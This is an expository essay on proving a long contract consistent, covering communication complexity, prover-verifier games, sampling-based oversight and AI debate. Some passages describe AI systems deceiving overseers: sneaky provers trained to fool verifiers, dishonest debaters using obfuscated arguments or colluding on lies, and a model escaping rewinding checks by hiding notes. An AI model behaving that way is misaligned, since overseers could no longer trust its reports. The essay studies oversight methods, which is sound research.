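Twenty binary digits are enough to number a million facts. Alice turns her half into a polynomial in 20 variables, one per digit, that equals 1 at the digits of every fact her half asserts and 0 at those of every other fact. Bob does the same for the facts his half denies. The sum has one term for each setting of the 20 digits.

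In the first round, the prover adds up the terms over all values of the last 19 digits and leaves the first digit as a variable z. The result is a polynomial of degree at most 2, so the prover can send it as three numbers. Its values at z = 0 and z = 1 should add up to the claimed total of zero. If they do, Alice and Bob choose a random number for z, and the prover must justify the polynomial's value there, which is a claim about a sum over only 19 digits. Each round removes one digit, so after 20 rounds the claim is only about the product of one value of Alice's polynomial and one value of Bob's. Alice sends Bob her value, and he checks the product.

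A prover who starts with a false total must send a false polynomial in the first round, since the true one wouldn't match that total. The false polynomial agrees with the true one at no more than two points, so the random choice almost always leaves the prover with another false claim to defend. Bob can check the final claim directly. With a 30-bit prime, the prover's chance of deceiving him is less than 1 in 20 million.

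In each round, the prover sends 90 bits and receives a 30-bit random number, so the whole conversation takes about 2,430 bits. This is less than the 11,400 bits Alice would need to send her whole set for the 2,000-clause contract, and it doesn't grow with the number of clauses. Doubling the number of possible facts adds one 120-bit round. Certifying a contradiction still takes 22 bits with no risk of error, but the gap between 22 and 2,430 is small compared with the gap between 22 and 200,000 for error-free certificates in the larger contract.

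The savings are in communication, not reading. Every clause in Alice's half affects the value she sends at the end. As with error-free certificates, someone could rewrite an unread clause to contradict another without the readers noticing. To accept consistent contracts with probability at least 2/3 and contradictory ones with probability at most 1/3, Alice and Bob must therefore give each clause at least a one-in-three chance of being read, and a higher chance if they want a smaller risk of error.

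### Tossing the coins first

An Arthur–Merlin (AM) protocol reverses the order of an MA protocol. Alice and Bob toss their coins first, and the prover sees the results before sending one proof. Göös, Pitassi and Watson (2014), in *Zero-Information Protocols and Unambiguity in Arthur–Merlin Communication*, describe an AM protocol as a random choice among error-free proof systems. An acceptable proof must exist for most coin results if the claim is true, and for only a minority if it is false.

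Computer scientists know very little about the limits of AM protocols. Göös and colleagues report a conjecture that set disjointness needs a number of bits proportional to n, which would mean that tossing the coins first doesn't shorten a proof of consistency much. But nobody had proved a lower bound above log n for any explicit function (one that can be written down rather than chosen at random), and Watson reported on 28 August 2026 that this was still the case. Some long-standing problems in the field have been solved since then. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list on Fortnow's website of AI-generated results as of 7 October, includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but none of its headings concerns AM communication.

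An example with a single possible fact suggests why AM bounds are so hard to prove. Alice and Bob each toss a coin, and the prover replies with one of four letters. If the contract is consistent, they will accept exactly one letter, and each of the four is equally likely to be the right one. If Alice's half asserts the fact and Bob's denies it, they will accept some letter half the time, but repeating the protocol makes this error rarer. An outsider who sees only the letter therefore learns nothing about which consistent contract Alice and Bob have. Researchers often prove that a conversation must be long by showing that it reveals a lot about the data. Göös and colleagues prove that every yes-or-no question has an AM protocol whose proofs give an outsider no such information, so that method cannot work here.

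The difficulty also affects MA protocols, for which nobody has proved a lower bound above order √n for any explicit function. Gavinsky studies a slightly stronger version of the MA model, to which all the known lower-bound methods also apply. He shows that its cost is at most proportional to the square root of n times the AM cost. Using those methods to prove an MA bound well above √n would therefore also prove something new about AM protocols.

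### Training a prover and a verifier

The polynomial protocols assume that somebody has already turned the contract into a table of zeros and ones. In the small example, r = 5 stands for a column that doesn't exist, and Alice can calculate values there only because her half is a table. A lawyer reading the contract couldn't supply those values, because there is no corresponding clause to judge.

Some AI researchers have instead trained the prover and the verifier. Cem Anil and colleagues proposed prover-verifier games in 2021. A verifier network learns to give the right answer while a more powerful prover network learns to persuade it of a particular answer, right or wrong. The hope is that the verifier will learn to trust only messages it can check.

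In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to language models that solve school mathematics problems. A "helpful" prover earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced a small verifier, and a "sneaky" prover earned them for incorrect solutions that convinced it. During training, the verifier became harder to fool, and people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions.

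Here the researchers measured soundness against the sneaky provers they had trained, and a new prover might still fool the verifier. The task was also much easier to check than a long contract. "Every step is correct" is a universal claim too, but a solution to a school problem has only a few steps, and the verifier can read them all. A persuasive explanation of why nothing conflicts in a 2,000-clause contract would give the verifier little to check.

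In 2024, Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues instead trained models to prove their answers to a verifier whose soundness is mathematically guaranteed. Chen and colleagues note that this requires a task that already has a suitable proof system.

### Proofs that rely on human judgment

Chen and colleagues try to extend such guarantees to tasks that depend on human judgment. They treat the person as an oracle, something that answers questions but whose workings nobody can see. A proof system "relativises" if it works for any oracle, and the classical results based on sum-check don't relativise. A 2025 theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan rules out an efficient system with one prover that works for every computation that uses an oracle. Some outputs depend on every answer the oracle gives, so the verifier would have to check all of those answers.

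Chen and colleagues therefore restrict themselves to robust computations, whose output stays the same even if a small share ε of the oracle's answers change. The prover claims to know how the person would answer each question, and proves that these answers lead to the stated output. If the output is false, more than a share ε of the answers must be wrong. The verifier can then ask the person a random sample of the questions. By the rule of three, a sample of about 3/ε questions will expose a wrong answer 95% of the time. If ε is 1%, that is 300 questions, whether the computation uses ten thousand or ten million.

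The prover must not be able to change its answers after learning which ones the verifier will check. It can commit to its answers in advance, using checksums or cryptography. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the fact that the prover is a computer program. The verifier saves the model's state, asks about one answer, restores the saved state and asks about another. The model can't adapt its second reply to the first question because the reset removes its record of that question. This fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset.

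Their method needs no cryptography, and after some preparation the verifier's running time hardly depends on the size of the computation. In an experiment with a program that recognises handwritten digits from six pixels, Guan and colleagues checked computations that used between 256 and about 67 million of the program's answers. The verifier had to look up a median of about 76 answers. Checking the largest computation took an eighth as long as running it directly, but checking was slower than running for computations that used fewer than about seven million answers.

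That experiment allowed only a one-in-a-trillion chance of error. Seventy-six random samples can achieve this only if a false output requires around 30% of the answers to be wrong, so the computations must have been very robust. A consistency check is at the opposite extreme. Suppose a person would judge each of the 1,999,000 pairs in the contract, and the output is "consistent" if no pair conflicts. Changing one answer can change the output, so the verifier can't safely skip any pair.

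Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement, because human judgment is unreliable and an output that depends on one answer doesn't mean much. They suggest making a task robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This makes individual judgments more reliable, but it doesn't make "no pair conflicts" robust in their sense. If five people judged each pair, changing three of the 9,995,000 answers could still reverse the verdict.

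In the motivating examples of both papers, a single passage can determine the right answer, and a random sample will probably miss it. Chen and colleagues want to verify that every passage of a contract is correct, a claim that one bad passage would make false. Guan and colleagues imagine a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company has broken, and a single memo might prove a violation.

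A lone prover can still give good evidence for a weaker claim, such as that fewer than 1% of the pairs conflict. Debate adds a second prover to point out any conflict, and so aims to establish the stronger claim that no pairs conflict.

A lone prover can also make the universal claim easier to check by changing what the person has to judge. Suppose an AI system translates each of the 2,000 clauses into a numbered fact that the clause asserts or denies. A person then checks 2,000 translations instead of 1,999,000 pairs, and a computer compares the fact numbers in well under a second, without using polynomials. At a minute per clause, the person's work would take about 33 hours, compared with 5,550 hours for the pairs. But the person has to check every translation, because a single mistake can hide a contradiction. They may also approve a wrong translation if a definition or exception elsewhere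 in the contract changes what the clause means.

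## Debate, where an opponent points to contradictions

In the simplest debate over the 2,000-clause contract, one AI system, the claimant, says that the contract is consistent. A second system, the opponent, either names two clauses as conflicting or gives up. The judge reads only any clauses named, and declares the contract contradictory if they conflict and consistent otherwise.

If the opponent plays perfectly, the verdict is always right. In a contradictory contract, the opponent can name a conflicting pair, such as clauses 212 and 1,745. In a consistent one, no pair conflicts, so the opponent can name any pair and lose. Naming one clause from each half takes 20 bits, and the fact numbers in the two clauses are 20 bits each, so the judge reads 60 bits for either verdict. With 100,000 clauses in each half, the judge would read 74 bits, whereas a consistency certificate would need about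 200,000. A person who takes ten seconds to compare two clauses would need ten seconds for the 2,000-clause contract instead of 5,550 hours.

### Why the lower bound still holds

The lower bound of nearly 2,000 bits applies to certificates, and the record of a debate is not a certificate. As before, let aᵢ be 1 if the first half asserts fact i, and let bᵢ be 1 if the second half denies it. With ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every", the two claims are:

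- contradictory: ∃i (aᵢ = 1 and bᵢ = 1)
- consistent: ∀i (aᵢ = 0 or bᵢ = 0)

A claim with a certificate has the form "there is a message that the checkers accept". "Contradictory" already has this form, with i as the message. The fooling set shows that putting "consistent" in the same form requires a long message. In a debate, the claim can stay in the form "for every i", and the opponent chooses i. The judge checks only that i and, if it passes, concludes that all the others would have passed too, because the opponent would otherwise have chosen one that failed.

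The record doesn't prove that last step. Suppose there are only two possible facts. The first half of contract A asserts neither fact, and its second half denies both. The first half of contract B asserts only fact 1, and its second half denies only fact 2. Both contracts are consistent, so the opponent can't name a real contradiction in either and may name fact 2 in both. Each time, the judge finds that the first half doesn't assert fact 2 and the second half denies it. Now combine the first half of B with the second half of A. The new contract contradicts itself because it both asserts and denies fact 1. But if the opponent names fact 2 again, the judge sees the same evidence as before and wrongly declares the contract consistent. A sound proof system can't allow this error, but a debate only has to produce the right verdict when the opponent plays well, and a good opponent would have named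 fact 1.

### From one move to many

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) use the same symbols to explain what an opponent adds. Let H be a person's verdict on an answer x to a question q. An AI system trained to satisfy that person can solve problems of the form ∃x H(q, x). With an opponent, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means there is an answer x that the person accepts whatever objection y the opponent raises. If one AI system drafts a contract and another attacks it, x is the draft and y is a pair of clauses that the second system claims contradict each other.

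Longer debates alternate between the two symbols. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters discuss where someone should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska, and the other suggests Bali because it is warmer. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. All the arguments about every destination would form an enormous tree, but the judge hears only one path through it. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A beginner can't evaluate a professional's opening move but can count the score at the end, and if both players are strong, a single game is evidence about the opening. In a debate over a contract, the claimant could use a longer exchange to quote an exception that reconciles the two clauses.

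Some inputs are too large for the judge to see, so Irving and colleagues let the debaters reveal small parts of them. This works only if the debaters can't fake what they reveal. The researchers tried it informally with a photograph of a cat or a dog that the two debaters could see and the judge could not. Each debater could reveal one pixel. If one lied about a pixel's colour, the other could reveal that pixel and win, so leaving the claim unchallenged amounted to admitting that it was true. An opponent's surrender in the contract debate means the same thing, provided the opponent knows the contract as well as those debaters knew the photograph.

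In an experiment with handwritten digits, the judge was a neural network that could identify a digit from six random non-blank pixels 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar each named a digit and took turns revealing the six pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. This fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to one digit in advance.

### Cross-examination

An opponent can't settle every dispute by pointing to two clauses. If a contract lists 2,000 payments and states the wrong total, no small group of payments proves the mistake. Irving and colleagues give a method for counting prime numbers that also works here. The claimant states a subtotal for each half of the list, and the opponent says which one is wrong. The claimant then splits that half in the same way, and after 11 rounds they disagree about a single payment.

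Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a method with fewer rounds, which they call cross-examination. The claimant writes out the whole calculation, in this case the running total after each payment, and the opponent points to one wrong step. The judge reads the number of that step (11 bits), the running totals before and after it (31 bits each) and the payment (20 bits), 93 bits in total.

In *Writeup*, a report on their work at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had used the term for something else. Their debaters could question several isolated copies of the other side, then show the judge any answers that didn't match. They introduced this because dishonest debaters kept exploiting ambiguity, claiming to have meant whatever suited them at the time. Two mismatched answers are a flaw certificate for the other side's argument.

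Each of the five defects in the earlier comparison required at least one side to account for all 2,000 clauses. In a debate between perfect players, the judge needs to read only a few:

| Defect | What the two sides do | Clauses the judge reads |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | The opponent names two clauses | 2 |
| Circular chain | The claimant writes out an order for all the steps, and the opponent names a clause that the order breaks | 1 |
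| Wrong total | The claimant writes out the running totals, and the opponent names a wrong addition | 1 |
| Missing definition | The claimant names the clause with the definition | 1 |
| Contradiction that no exception removes | The opponent names two clauses, and the claimant may name an exception | 2 or 3 |

### Debate query complexity

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate query complexity to find out how little a judge can read in general. Two debaters see all n bits of an input and take turns writing messages, one arguing that the answer to a yes-or-no question about the input is "yes" and the other that it is "no". The judge reads ℓ bits in total, from the input or the messages, and can choose each bit after seeing the previous ones. The debate query complexity of the question is the smallest ℓ for which the debater who is right always has a strategy that wins against anything the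 other does. The messages can be any length, because only the bits the judge reads count.

The simplified contract with a million possible facts is an input of two million bits, one aᵢ and one bᵢ for each fact. The opponent writes the 20-bit number of a fact, and the judge reads that number and looks up the fact's two bits, reading 22 bits in total.

No debate could do much better. The first bit that the judge reads is always in the same place, the second can be in either of two places, the third in any of four, and so on. Over all possible debates, a judge who reads ℓ bits can therefore look in at most 2^ℓ − 1 places. If the judge never looked at some bit of the input in any debate, changing that bit could not change the verdict, even though it would change the right answer for some contracts. So 2^ℓ − 1 must be at least two million, which means ℓ must be at least 21. By the same argument,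 the judge must read at least log₂ n bits to settle any question whose answer can depend on each of its n input bits.

Cross-examination gives an upper bound for any question that a circuit can answer. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one by a fixed rule such as AND or OR. The debate has three steps:

1. The claimant writes down the output of every gate.
2. The opponent names one gate, either because its output doesn't follow from its two inputs or because it is the final gate and its output is against the claimant.
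3. The judge reads the gate's number, its output and its two inputs, and checks them.

If the claimant is wrong, the opponent can always name a gate whose recorded value doesn't follow from its inputs, because a record with no such gate would end with the right answer. Naming one of s gates takes ⌈log₂ s⌉ bits, so the judge reads at most ⌈log₂ s⌉ + 3 bits.

For a million facts, the circuit needs a million AND gates to test whether each fact is both asserted and denied, and 999,999 OR gates to combine the results. The total is about two million gates, and the judge reads 21 + 3 = 24 bits. Suppose the contract asserts and denies fact 48,310. The claimant must write 0 for the final gate to avoid losing immediately. Then either the value written for that fact's AND gate is wrong, or it is 1 and the value written for one of the OR gates between it and the final gate is wrong. The one-move game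 needs two fewer bits, but cross-examination works for any circuit, and a circuit with a trillion gates would need only 43 bits.

Irving and colleagues had shown that debates with polynomial-length messages and a polynomial-time judge can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues is that the judge needs to read only O(log n) bits to decide any problem that such debates can decide. The two sides first hold the original debate. The claimant then writes out every step the original judge would have taken to reach a verdict, the opponent points to a wrong one, and the new judge checks only that step.

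The converse is also true, so a question that needs only O(log n) bits of reading has an efficient debate. Its judge can look in only a polynomial number of places, which means that the debaters can leave out every round that the judge would never look at. (Strictly speaking, the theorem is about PSPACE/poly, which also gives the judge a table of advice that depends only on the length of the input.)

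Brown-Cohen and colleagues say in their conclusion that a million-bit input requires only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. This figure leaves out a constant factor. If the original judge's calculation had n³ steps, naming one of them would take 60 bits and the judge would read 63, which is still very little. The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

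Random checks greatly reduced the work of certifying consistency with a single prover, but they hardly help in a debate. A judge who makes random choices and may be wrong a third of the time still has to read at least log₂ n − 3 bits, which is 18 for the simplified contract. It is also hard to show that any specific problem needs much more than log₂ n bits. Proving that a problem with easily checked solutions needs log₂ n + 6 bits would show that circuits for it need at least 8n gates. When the paper appeared in February 2026, the best proven lower bound of that kind was about 5n gates.

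### What a verdict of "consistent" proves

If the opponent names clauses 212 and 1,745, the verdict can convince people who took no part in the debate, such as a buyer who sees the record a year later and reads the two clauses. A careless judge may accept a false flaw, as the AI judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) did when critics could write at any length. Anyone who rereads the clauses can correct that mistake.

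The verdict "consistent" isn't transferable in this way. The opponent gives up if the contract has no contradiction, but also after overlooking one or agreeing to keep quiet about it. The record is the same in each case, so the buyer can learn from it only that this opponent named no contradiction. Even if the opponent is honest, the verdict is no stronger than the result of a search with the same recall that finds nothing.

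Cross-examination produces a longer record. Checking all two million gates against the contract would give a complete proof of consistency, but that proof would be as long as the contract's own table of bits. Someone who checks only the gate the opponent named has to trust that the opponent checked the others.

The judge may have reasons outside the record to trust the opponent, such as knowing how its developers trained it. Irving and colleagues make debate a zero-sum game, in which one side can win only if the other loses. They considered rewarding both sides for honesty, but since nobody can define honesty in advance, the two could collude by telling consistent lies. They also want the two sides to be about equally strong, because a much stronger claimant might tell lies that the opponent can't refute. Using the same model for both sides achieves this, although two copies of a model may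 well overlook the same contradictions.

An opponent can also lose its skill during training. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both sides learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and are unprepared when one starts lying again.

Barnes and colleagues state the rule behind all such verdicts, which is that the judge assumes a debater's argument is correct if the other debater can't show a flaw in it. They warn that a dishonest debater could exploit this rule with an argument so large that the other side can't locate the flaw. A buyer who doubts the seller's opponent can appoint another one and repeat the debate. If the new opponent finds a contradiction, that settles the question for everyone, but if it finds none, the next buyer will have the same doubts about the new opponent.

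### Judges who saw only quotations

The first successful tests of debate on long texts took place in 2023 and 2024, with judges who could not read the text. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), two debaters had read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters, and the judge had to choose between two answers to a difficult question about it. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for the wrong one. Each could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The website highlighted quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

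*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stories and questions from the same collection, but its debaters were language models. Its judges included both people and models. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story. The table shows how often the judges chose the right answer. The full-text figures for human judges are estimates because neither team tested people who had read the story.

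| Experiment | No help | One adviser | Debate | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: human debaters, human judges | about 50% | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| Michael and colleagues: GPT-4 debaters, human judges | about 50% | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues: AI debaters, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues: AI debaters, AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

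The human debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, but the judges' accuracy came within nine percentage points of the estimated ceiling. Having an opponent made the biggest difference when the dishonest side was skilled at lying. Dishonest human advisers deceived the judges 40% of the time, while GPT-4 defended wrong answers so badly that judges did better when it argued for a wrong answer than when it argued for the right one.

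The experiments also give some idea of how often a capable opponent fails to use what it knows. In 46% of the human debates where the judge chose the wrong answer, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence. Those cases made up roughly 7% of all the human debates. The debaters were mostly experienced competitive debaters with the whole story in front of them. Khan and colleagues likewise found that the most common cause of wrong verdicts was a weak argument from the honest side, usually with poorly chosen quotations.

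It isn't clear how much the arguing itself helped. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested AI debaters and judges on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. On the three tasks with an article hidden from the judge, debate was better than no help for all but the weakest judge, but every judge did best when it could read the article itself. On the other tasks, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate gave little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, take this pattern as a sign that some of the earlier gains came from retrieving evidence rather than from checking it better. Kenton and colleagues also point out that in one of the tests by Khan and colleagues, judges did better with the quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments.

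Khan and colleagues say that their results depend on verified evidence, because without it a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge couldn't tell. But the verification is a text match, so it proves only that the quoted words are in the document. Other passages may change what those words mean. A genuine quotation about "the Trademarks" can still mislead a judge who hasn't seen how the contract defines the term, unless the other side quotes the definition. Verification also helps the opponent more than the claimant, because no pair of quoted clauses can prove that the whole contract is consistent.

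The models in these experiments are now well out of date. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran newer tests, without a hidden passage, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance. In these debates too, one side always defended a true statement and the other a false one, so they don't show how well judges do when an opponent looks for a flaw and gives up.

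## How hard it is for the opponent to find the contradiction

With a perfect opponent, the judge in a debate over the 2,000-clause contract reads only two clauses. But the opponent first has to find those two clauses among 1,999,000 pairs, a search the judge would otherwise have to do. That is easy in the simplified contract, because a computer can sort 2,000 fact numbers in an instant. With ordinary clauses, the opponent has to work out what they mean together, as any other searcher would.

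An AI opponent may well be able to compare two million pairs of clauses, but it can't check every combination if a contradiction may involve more than two. In the earlier building project example, ten clauses conflicted as a group although any nine of them were compatible. There are about 3 × 10²⁶ groups of ten in a document of 2,000 clauses, so to find a conflict like that, the opponent needs some idea of where to look.

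### Flaws that neither side can locate

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe a problem they encountered when people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither knew which step was at fault. They call this an obfuscated argument. The honest debater can reply only that each step has a small chance of being false, and when the judge checks a step, it almost always turns out to be true.

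Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Fast tests show that it isn't prime, but they don't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can pick a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no factor between 1 and X, and none between X and itself. At least one of these claims is false. But an opponent who could always tell which one could find a factor by repeating the question on smaller and smaller ranges, and RSA encryption relies on this being infeasible. If the opponent guesses at each stage instead, the judge will almost certainly check a range that contains no factor, and the dishonest debater will win.

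A dishonest opponent can also claim that some step must be wrong in an honest argument of the same length. Barnes and Christiano don't expect the trick with RSA-2048 itself to fool anyone, since the honest side could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. They found no similar rebuttal in the physics debates. A debater there could choose a sub-claim that had about a 50% chance of being true if his answer was wrong, assume it, and repeat this until he had enough false assumptions to support the answer. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano give examples but no success rate, so it isn't clear how often the tactic would work.

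They concluded that a judge can trust a long argument only if a random search would expose its flaws. This is possible if the argument is short, or if it would still be right with a few flaws in it. The argument that none of the 1,999,000 pairs conflicts is long, and a single flaw would make it wrong.

### Writing everything out, or estimating probabilities

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscated arguments by making the claimant write out the whole argument. For the contract, the claimant could write 1,999,000 lines, one for each pair of clauses, stating that the two are compatible. As in cross-examination, the opponent points to a wrong line, and the judge rules on that line alone. The honest side then needs only a polynomial amount of work, even against a dishonest side with unlimited computing power, and the number of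 human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

Long contracts are also their main example, and they mention companies and governments that lost millions because of misplaced commas. But the method works only when the full argument is short enough to write down, which rules out listing every group of ten clauses. The opponent must also be able to tell whether each line is right. After training, they plan to run the debate without a human judge and trust the claimant's output unless the opponent points out a flaw, so nobody else would catch a contradiction that the opponent overlooks.

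Prover-estimator debate keeps the argument short by changing the opponent's task to estimating the probability that each sub-claim is true (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, 2026). The claimant must then choose a sub-claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low. Suppose one of an argument's 100 sub-claims is false, but neither side knows which. The opponent can give each a 1% chance of being false. Whichever one the claimant chooses, the estimate will usually be off by just one percentage point, so the claimant gains very little. The opponent can win without finding the flaw, using not much more computing power than the claimant.

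The drawback is that an honest claimant can lose too. If the contract is consistent, a dishonest opponent can claim that exactly one of the 1,999,000 pairs conflicts, with each pair equally likely. This claim implies that the contract certainly contradicts itself, yet the probability it gives for any particular pair is off by only one in 1,999,000. The protocol therefore rejects even correct arguments if their conclusions depend on such tiny differences, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. The first version of this work, released in 2025, defined the condition in a way that made its main theorem false. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error.

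### Fractional block sensitivity

The same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen then wrote *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026). It uses a quantity called fractional block sensitivity to measure how easily a few wrong sub-answers can go unnoticed in an argument and still change its conclusion.

Suppose the claimant divides a claim into q sub-claims and says whether each is true or false. A rule that everyone agreed on in advance turns these answers into an overall verdict. A group of sub-claims is sensitive if the verdict would change if the claimant were wrong about exactly that group. Now give each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive group add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight:

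minimise t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q, subject to Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over every sensitive group.

The opponent can use these weights to choose at random which sub-claim to check, picking each with probability proportional to its weight. The chance that it picks from any given sensitive group is then at least 1 divided by the total weight. If the claimant's verdict is false, the sub-claims the claimant got wrong form a sensitive group, because correcting exactly those would give the true verdict. So the opponent has at least that chance of picking a false sub-claim, even if it doesn't know which ones are false.

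Li and colleagues compare two rules. Under the first, the verdict is "true" only when all q sub-claims hold, so each sub-claim is a sensitive group by itself. Every weight must be at least 1, and weights of exactly 1 are enough, so the sensitivity is q. The second rule is a majority vote. Suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if most published papers support it, and the claimant says that two-thirds of them do. If the majority is actually against it, the claimant must have wrongly counted at least one-sixth of all the papers as supportive. That is at least a quarter of the papers the claimant counted as supportive, so checking one of these at random has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing a mistake. The sensitivity is therefore 4, however many papers there are.

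The sensitivity depends on the claimant's answers as well as on the rule. If the claimant says only 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a mistake about any one of the 50 would reverse the majority. The sensitivity is then 50, and the opponent may have to check all of them.

The debate has a limit ρ on the sensitivity and a fixed number of stages, d:

1. The claimant divides the current claim into sub-claims and states an answer to each. If the agreed rule doesn't turn these into the answer the claimant has already given, the claimant loses.
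2. The opponent calculates the sensitivity at those answers. If it is above ρ, the claimant loses.
3. Otherwise, the opponent picks one sub-claim at random, in proportion to the weights, and this becomes the claim for the next stage.
4. After d stages, the judge decides the remaining sub-claim directly. The claimant wins if the judge agrees with its answer.

If the original claim is false, each stage has at least a 1/ρ chance of passing a false claim on to the next. Over d stages, the claimant therefore loses with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ, whatever it does. With ρ = 4 and three stages, this is 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions would catch a false claim 95% of the time. With 99 sub-claims at each stage, checking everything would take 99³ judgments, or nearly a million.

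An honest claimant who can answer every sub-claim and keep the sensitivity within the limit always wins. Honesty is therefore the best strategy for both sides on every question, whatever the other side does. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate is weaker because it holds only on average over many questions and because the opponent may have to adapt its strategy to the particular claimant.

### "No pair conflicts" and "at most 1% of pairs conflict"

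Suppose each sub-claim about the contract is that one pair of clauses is compatible. "No pair conflicts" is true only if all 1,999,000 sub-claims hold, so its sensitivity is 1,999,000. If the limit ρ is any lower, an honest claimant with a consistent contract loses at step 2. If ρ is high enough, the opponent picks a pair at random and has a one in 1,999,000 chance of exposing a lone contradiction, so the debate is no better than checking random pairs.

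More stages don't help. The claimant could divide the pairs in half, then divide one half again, and so on until a single pair remains. The sensitivity would be only 2 at each stage, but over 21 stages it would multiply to 2²¹, or 2,097,152.

Now suppose that the claimant says only that at most 1% of pairs conflict. One percent of 1,999,000 is 19,990, so this claim is false only if at least 19,991 pairs conflict. If the claimant says that every pair is compatible, the sensitive groups are those with at least 19,991 pairs. A weight of 1/19,991 on every pair meets the condition, and the total is

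1,999,000 / 19,991 ≈ 100.

No other choice of weights has a smaller total. The 19,991 lightest pairs also form a sensitive group, so their weights must average at least 1/19,991, and the other pairs are no lighter. About 300 random checks would therefore expose a false claim 95% of the time. At ten seconds per pair, these checks would take 50 minutes.

The claimant needs some room for error to get this result. If it admits that 0.9% of the pairs conflict, 2,000 more conflicts would make its claim false. These could be anywhere among the 1,981,009 pairs it calls compatible, so the sensitivity rises to 1,981,009 / 2,000, or about 990. If it admits that 19,990 pairs conflict, one more conflict would make the claim false, and the sensitivity is almost two million again.

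The claim that the contract contradicts itself is at the other extreme. If the claimant says that clauses 212 and 1,745 conflict and that every other pair is compatible, the verdict changes only if the claimant is wrong about that one pair. The sensitivity is therefore 1, and checking that pair is enough.

| Claim | What the claimant says about the pairs | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| The contract contradicts itself | Clauses 212 and 1,745 conflict | 1 |
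| At most 1% of pairs conflict | No pair conflicts | about 100 |
| At most 1% of pairs conflict | 0.9% of pairs conflict | about 990 |
| At most 1% of clauses are in conflict with another | No pair conflicts | about 182,000 |
| No pair conflicts | No pair conflicts | 1,999,000 |

### Is the weaker claim enough?

A guarantee that at most 1% of clause pairs conflict is too weak for a contract of 2,000 clauses. It allows 19,990 contradictions, so the average clause could conflict with about 20 others.

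A more useful claim would be that at most 1% of the clauses (20) conflict with any other. This claim is far more sensitive, because 11 conflicting pairs can involve 22 clauses. Ten pairs can involve at most 20, so every sensitive group has at least 11 pairs, and the sensitivity is 1,999,000 / 11, or about 182,000. Catching a false claim 95% of the time would take more than half a million random checks. That is fewer checks than testing every pair, but it would still take a person about 1,500 hours.

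Weak claims can be enough when the conclusion combines a lot of evidence. One bad paper doesn't change the majority result in a scientific literature, and a company deciding which of two rule books to revise first may only need to know which has more conflicts. Weak claims are not enough when somebody will rely on individual passages. If one clause lets the buyer cancel and another forbids it, a dispute over cancellation may depend on those two clauses alone, even if all the others are compatible.

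Li and colleagues defend the limit on sensitivity much as Chen and colleagues defend robustness, by pointing out that human judgment is unreliable. Their concern is reasonable, since a judge who wrongly sees a conflict in one compatible pair out of a thousand would report about 2,000 conflicts in a consistent contract. But the contract's owner doesn't have to settle for a weaker claim, because the judge could take more time over the pairs that look suspicious, as CLASH's second stage does.

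### The matching lower bound

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better if human judgment is a black box, meaning that the only way to learn what the judge would say about a sub-claim is to ask. They count the opponent's and the judge's questions to the black box together, and assume that the opponent is honest and helps the judge. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at each of d stages and every final question is different, being right with probability 1 − ε takes at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ questions.

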